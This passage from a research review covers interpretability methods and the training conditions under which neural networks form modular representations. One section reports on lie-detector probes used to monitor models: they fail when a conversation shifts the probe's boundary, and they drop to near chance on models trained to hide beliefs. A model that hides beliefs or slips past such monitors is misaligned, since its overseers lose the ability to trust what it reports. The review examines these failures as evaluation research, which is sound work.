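Standard SAEs capture some of the slow part, but less than the predictable code does. In stories, the predictable code was similar for tokens from the same event, while SAE features mostly grouped tokens by word. The predictable code also gave better results on sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a much smoother path.

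Most of this evidence concerns similarity rather than what the model uses. One causal test used words arranged in a hidden grid. Replacing the last word's predictable code with another word's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Swapping other codes did so for none of them. Training was sometimes unstable, and in a deep layer of a Llama model the novel part came to dominate. Lubana and colleagues present the method as an example that others should improve on.

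Temporal Feature Analysis also only partly solves the problem that the factuality experiments raise. It drops the assumption that features are independent over time, but both parts use the same dictionary D, so each feature still has one direction throughout the text. A factuality feature could still reverse. The method might help in a different way, by showing that a conversation has moved into a context where an existing probe is unreliable, but the researchers didn't test this.

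### Monitoring models with probes

A developer might want to use a truth probe to interrupt a model when it outputs something it represents as false. This would have failed in the chakras conversation, because the false answers moved to the factual side of the probe's boundary as the model began to give them. Checking the probe with general knowledge questions during the conversation wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the probe still classified those correctly. The check would have had to include questions about chakras.

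Developers also have to decide what should count as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because the user sees the same false claim either way. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead require the model to believe the opposite of what it says. They point out that some role-play prompts may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case a lie detector should not flag the statement.

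Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. All four worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging because the reversals in Gemma were stronger in larger models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. The median accuracy of the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

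More varied training data should help, and Ying and colleagues recommend it, but they warn that it can't cover every kind of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95 per cent probability that it has no hidden goal. They think a detector could still be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than specifically to lying.

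## Which training conditions produce modules

Networks that perform the same task can be organised very differently inside. ReLU and softplus networks developed more clusters of specialised units than tanh networks. In mixture-of-experts models, experts specialised more when developers balanced the experts' load over more varied text. Researchers have tried to explain such differences using networks small enough to analyse mathematically or train in large numbers. Their explanations involve penalties on activity, the combinations of values in the training data, the dimensionality of the input and the size of the initial weights.

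### The cost of a mixed unit

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked which representation is cheapest for a network under two constraints borrowed from biology. Activity can't be negative, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, and both activity and connections cost energy. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which encodes several variables, called sources, in its hidden units and then reconstructs them exactly. A source might be an animal's position or the colour of an object. Training minimises

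average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²), with every z ≥ 0,

where z is the vector of hidden activity, W_in and W_out hold the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and λ sets how much the weights cost relative to activity.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated sources, s1 and s2, which both average zero. A mixed unit responds to both:

z = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + b

The alternative is a pair of specialised units, w1 s1 + b1 and w2 s2 + b2. Since the sources are sometimes negative, every unit needs a constant, its bias, to keep its activity from falling below zero. The bias costs energy on every input, so the cheapest network uses the smallest one that works. The rest of the activity cost is the same for both designs and cancels out. The mixed unit is therefore cheaper when

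b² < b1² + b2².

If both weights are 1 and the sources take the four combinations (±1, ±1) equally often, the sum s1 + s2 can fall to −2, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, while each specialised unit needs a bias of only 1. If the combinations are instead (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), each source can still fall to −1, but never both at once, so a bias of 1 is enough for the mixed unit too.

| Values of (s1, s2) | b² | b1² + b2² | Average squared activity, mixed | Average squared activity, specialised |
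|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The units should therefore specialise when the data are the four corners and mix when the data form a cross. A mixed representation also needs another unit, such as one for s1 − s2, to recover both sources, but the same comparison applies to that unit. The difference depends on whether the sources reach their extreme values together, and correlation can't explain it because the sources are uncorrelated in both datasets.

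### The range condition

The full theorem covers any finite dataset and any number of sources, including correlated ones. Geometrically, it compares two shapes on a plot with one axis per source. One is the tightest convex outline around the data points, and the other is an ellipse that Dorrell and colleagues calculate from the sources' lowest values and the correlations between them. If the ellipse fits inside the outline, every unit in the optimal network responds to at most one source. If it doesn't, some units mix sources. In the example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 for both datasets. The four corners form a square that is just large enough to contain the circle, but the cross-shaped data form a diamond that is too small to contain it.

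It follows that the units will specialise if the data include every combination of the sources' extreme values, even if the sources are strongly correlated. For example, height and weight are correlated, but a network of this kind would still encode them in separate units if its training data included a few people who were very tall and very light, and a few who were very short and very heavy, along with the more usual combinations.

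The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so even extremely rare combinations matter. In one demonstration, removing a single data point changed the best solution from specialised to mixed. When the network could trade some accuracy for lower energy use, very rare combinations no longer affected the solution. A realistic network should therefore be less sensitive to single examples than the theorem suggests.

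The condition doesn't depend on λ. For a given strength of encoding, the weight penalty is smallest when the network encodes the sources along perpendicular directions. Two directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart need output weights with a total squared size of 2.67, compared with 2 if they are perpendicular. Specialised units always encode the sources along perpendicular directions, but so do the mixed units for s1 + s2 and s1 − s2. The weight penalty therefore doesn't favour either kind of unit, and the activity penalty determines whether units are specialised or mixed.

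Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, explain why the ban on negative activity has this effect. If negative activity were allowed, rotating the whole representation could scramble what each unit responds to without using more energy or reducing accuracy. The ban rules out many of these rotations because they would push some activity below zero. Dorrell and colleagues proved that if the units' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal representation with the same geometry contains the same units, though perhaps in a different order.

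The 2026 paper also complicates the range condition. The original theorem assumes that the sources reach the network along perpendicular directions. If two sources arrive along similar directions, the weight cost favours encoding them along similar directions in the hidden layer too. This can make a network mix sources that it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. Predicting whether units will specialise therefore requires knowing both which combinations of sources occur in the data and how the input encodes the sources.

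### Tests in nonlinear networks

The theorem applies only to linear networks, but Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, they trained a ReLU network on images with a single bright pixel. The network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Hidden units specialised in either region or position when the two were independent and the network was trained under biological constraints, including penalties on activity and weights. The units did not specialise when those constraints were removed.

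The researchers then removed some combinations of region and position from the training data. Removing the corners, where both numbers were extreme, made the units much more mixed, but removing the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically. Adding correlations while keeping all the combinations had less effect than removing corners, even when both changes made region and position equally informative about each other. The effects ranked the same way in an autoencoder with a nonlinear encoder and in a network trained on realistic images.

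Linear recurrent networks trained to produce two waves with different frequencies provide another test of the theory. If one wave is exactly twice as fast as the other, it peaks whenever the slower one is at its lowest point, so they never reach their lowest points together. The theory predicts mixed units in this case, and the networks developed them. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the units specialised. A related task gave the same results in ReLU networks.

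Dorrell and colleagues also used the theory to explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. When the possible rewards stayed in fixed places all day, the cells' firing patterns shifted towards the rewards, which mixed information about space and reward. When periods with fixed rewards alternated with periods of random ones, the cells continued to encode only space. The researchers also trained networks to track their own position and a reward. The networks kept separate units for position and reward as long as some rooms had random rewards, even if most did not.

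These experiments also show that a specialised unit can appear to have mixed selectivity if the experimenter hasn't measured the variable it tracks. In another simulation, each unit tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units tracking the third were mixed. The same could be true of some apparently mixed units in larger networks.

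### Low-dimensional inputs and context

Sources can also matter in different ways in different contexts. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied networks that apply different rules to the same input, as a shopper might choose ripe bananas for a snack now but greener ones for tomorrow. Each network had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. Its input specified three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and which of two contexts applied. In each context, the network had to sort the inputs into two categories using a different random rule, and it learned between one and 20 such tasks at once.

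The researchers varied how the input encoded this information. In a low-dimensional input, each variable had its own direction, so colour and shape were separate. In a high-dimensional one, each combination of values had its own direction, so green squares and red circles had nothing in common. Most inputs were a blend of the two.

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate groups of units for each context | Separate groups of units for each context |
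| High-dimensional | No modules | Separate subspaces for each context |

Specialised groups of units therefore depended on the input and only a little on the number of tasks. Each group is active in one context and nearly silent in the other, like h1 and h2 in the two-cue network. The subspace modules resemble the rotated version of that network. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), a later version of the study, extends the conclusion to complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent tasks as one example.

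Context encourages modules because a single linear rule usually can't serve both contexts. If the hidden layer handles the contexts separately, each half of the problem becomes easy. A network could also divide the inputs in other ways, such as by colour, and this may work for one task. But each additional task rules out some of the alternatives, while dividing by context always works. If each rule depends on just one of three relevant features, the expected number of alternatives that still work after T tasks is

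3 × (2/3)^T.

This is 2 after one task and about 0.05 after ten.

When the input is high-dimensional, a linear readout can learn every rule directly from it, so the network does not need modules. Modules can still develop because the required outputs have their own structure, which differs between contexts. The hidden layer takes on this structure as the number of tasks grows.

When an input blends low-dimensional and high-dimensional parts, whether a network develops specialised units appears to depend on which part it can learn from faster. Johnston and Fusi trained separate networks on each part and compared how fast they learned. In networks trained on the full blend, specialised units began to disappear at about the point where the high-dimensional part allowed faster learning. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the high-dimensional part, so specialised units survived in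 a wider range of blends.

All of these networks used ReLU units, so nonnegative activity alone isn't enough to produce specialised units. This is consistent with the range condition, which also depends on an energy cost that Johnston and Fusi don't list among their training settings.

Modules had drawbacks as well as benefits. Networks with low-dimensional inputs were quicker to learn a new context whose rules matched those of an earlier one. When the rules were unrelated to anything the network had learned, networks with the highest-dimensional inputs were faster, although the overall pattern was less consistent.

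### Rich and lazy learning

The same network can also solve a task in different ways depending on how large its weights are before training. With large initial weights, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point and training mostly adjusts the output weights, which researchers call lazy learning. With small initial weights, training reorganises the hidden layer around the task, which they call rich learning.

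*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared rich and lazy ReLU networks that judged the horizontal position of a blurred spot in one task and its vertical position in the other. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but they needed eight of the nine main dimensions of their hidden activity to keep performing perfectly, while rich networks needed only three of six. Rich networks also performed better on noisy images.

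Lazy and rich networks also differed in their geometry. A lazy network represented both positions in both tasks, much as the image did. A rich network shrank differences in whichever position was irrelevant to the task, so each task's representations varied mainly along one axis, and the two tasks' axes were perpendicular. These representations, which Flesch and colleagues call orthogonal, reduce interference because changes in the irrelevant position hardly affect the output.

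Rich networks did this with specialised units. One task cue tended to raise a hidden unit's input, while the other pushed it below zero, where the ReLU silenced the unit. The two-cue network is a hand-built version of this mechanism. Up to about 60 per cent of the hidden units responded in only one task. Removing all of them lowered accuracy to about 70 per cent, while removing the units that responded in both tasks had no effect. Removing the units for just one task harmed only that task, which is a double dissociation. Lazy networks did not show this pattern.

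Flesch and colleagues found that a network that started in the lazy regime, with large initial weights, also developed orthogonal representations when they added a penalty on large weights. This penalty resembles the one on weights in the range theory, which suggests that the two lines of work may describe related pressures. However, the range theory describes a network that has already reached the optimal solution, whereas the difference between rich and lazy learning concerns which solution training reaches.

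### Comparisons with human and monkey brains

Flesch and colleagues also trained 32 people to judge pictures of trees by branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. Brain scans after training showed orthogonal representations in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. Activity in early visual areas mainly reflected branch density in both tasks. People with more clearly orthogonal representations confused the two rules less, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.38. But scans combine the activity of many neurons, so they can't show whether individual neurons were specialised.

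To study single neurons, the researchers reanalysed recordings that another group published in 2013, from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. An orthogonal arrangement best fitted the recordings from one monkey, but a model based on only one of the two features fitted the other monkey's recordings better, so the support from monkeys comes from a single animal.

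In December 2022 Flesch and colleagues published a correction, after the team that made the original recordings pointed out that the colour and motion labels were swapped in several figures. The error doesn't affect whether the two representations are perpendicular, but any conclusion about which feature the neurons favoured should be based on the corrected figures.

### Learning without a cue

Small initial weights are not always an advantage. In *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict the next object in a sequence. The sequence switched between two contexts, and most objects were followed by a different object in each. The input included no explicit context cue, so the networks had to infer the context from recent objects.

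Only one of the initial weight settings tested, an intermediate one, produced networks that beat chance in both contexts when the wrong option was the object that would have come next in the other context. In these networks, context changed the pattern of activity across the whole hidden layer. In networks with the smallest initial weights, relatively few units were sensitive to context. These networks scored about 90 per cent on the context they had seen last and below 60 per cent on the other.

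Too little training might explain part of this, because rich learning is slow and Peck and colleagues gave the networks only as much experience as their human participants had. But the same networks perfectly learned the pairs that never changed. They also adapted slowly when the context switched, so inferring the context seems to have been difficult in itself. Flesch and colleagues' networks didn't have to infer the context because they received a cue on every trial. The best initial weights therefore seem to depend on whether the input identifies the context, although the two studies also used different architectures.

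### When a modular architecture makes a difference

Designers can also build modules into a network, hoping that learning a new task won't overwrite an old one. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) tested when this changes what a network learns. The networks learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. They then learned a second task with new plants, in which the angle was the same, slightly different or very different, before returning to the first task.

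One architecture had a single recurrent layer. The other sent the inputs for each task to a separate recurrent module and combined the modules' outputs in a shared readout. With large initial weights, the representations were high-dimensional and the two architectures behaved alike. With small initial weights, the representations were low-dimensional, and learning the second task interfered more with the first in the single-layer network than in the modular network, which remained stable.

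The arrangement of the modular network's representations also depended on task similarity. Subspaces stayed closely aligned when the angle was the same, moved apart somewhat when it was slightly different, and separated most when it was very different. The single network showed a weaker version of this pattern. Korte and colleagues suggest that the best design for learning a series of tasks would adjust the overlap between representations to the similarity of the tasks, instead of separating the representations as much as possible.

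The result on interference is not very surprising, since the modular network receives the task's identity and keeps the new plants out of the old module. The graded alignment is more interesting but harder to interpret. The researchers say they grouped the hidden states by each stimulus's "feature" before comparing subspaces, but elsewhere they use that word for the season, so it isn't certain that the angles compare the two tasks. They also acknowledge that changing the initial weights affects both a network's dimensionality and how easily it trains.

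The units in these networks used tanh, so their activity could be negative. Whether learning is rich or lazy therefore affects a network's geometry even without the nonnegativity constraint that Dorrell and colleagues rely on.

### From small networks to transformers

In all of these studies, training could produce modules but did not do so automatically. Networks tended to separate functions when this was an efficient or fast way to fit the data, and ReLU units made the separation more likely to be visible in individual units. Most of the results also indicate that high-dimensional representations reduce the pressure to form modules, because a simple readout can then handle many tasks without them.

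The theory gives little reason to expect specialised coordinates in a transformer's residual stream, where activity can be negative, but the transformer could still use separate subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. The models saw only each token's number, which did not show that the token had parts.

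To predict the next token, a model has to track how likely each of the five processes is to be in each of its three states. It could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or it could track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes were independent, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the models' activations, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Shai and colleagues trained the models without weight decay, which penalises large weights, so this kind of separation doesn't require an explicit penalty on weights.

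Tracking processes separately can lose information. Suppose someone learns only that two coins landed the same way up. Each coin still has a 50 per cent chance of showing heads, so a separate probability for each coin leaves out what the person learned. Shai and colleagues created a similar situation by replacing some tokens with random ones. The models still compressed their representations to about ten dimensions early in training, then expanded them later if enough tokens had been replaced.

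The researchers interpret this as a bias towards separate representations even when these make predictions worse. Another possible explanation is that tracking each process separately brings the largest gains early on, much as the faster part of the input prevailed in Johnston and Fusi's networks. The experiment examined what the subspaces represent, but the researchers didn't remove one to see whether predictions about the other processes stayed accurate.

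Other assumptions limit how far these results apply to large language models. The hidden layers of MLP blocks meet the requirement of nonnegative activity if they use ReLU, but many current models use activation functions that allow negative values. The range theorem also requires more hidden units than sources, so it doesn't cover models that rely on superposition. The convexity results in the 2026 paper generally require more neurons than data points, a condition that language models trained on trillions of tokens are far from meeting.

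The data also differ. In these experiments, the researchers chose a few sources and knew which combinations occurred. Nobody has a complete list of the sources behind ordinary text, so the range condition can't yet predict which of a language model's features should have their own units. The findings on training are easier to apply. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, and a similar penalty was enough to produce orthogonal task representations in Flesch and colleagues' small networks. Nobody knows yet whether it has the same effect in a large transformer, but researchers could start by varying the penalty in models like those of Shai and colleagues.
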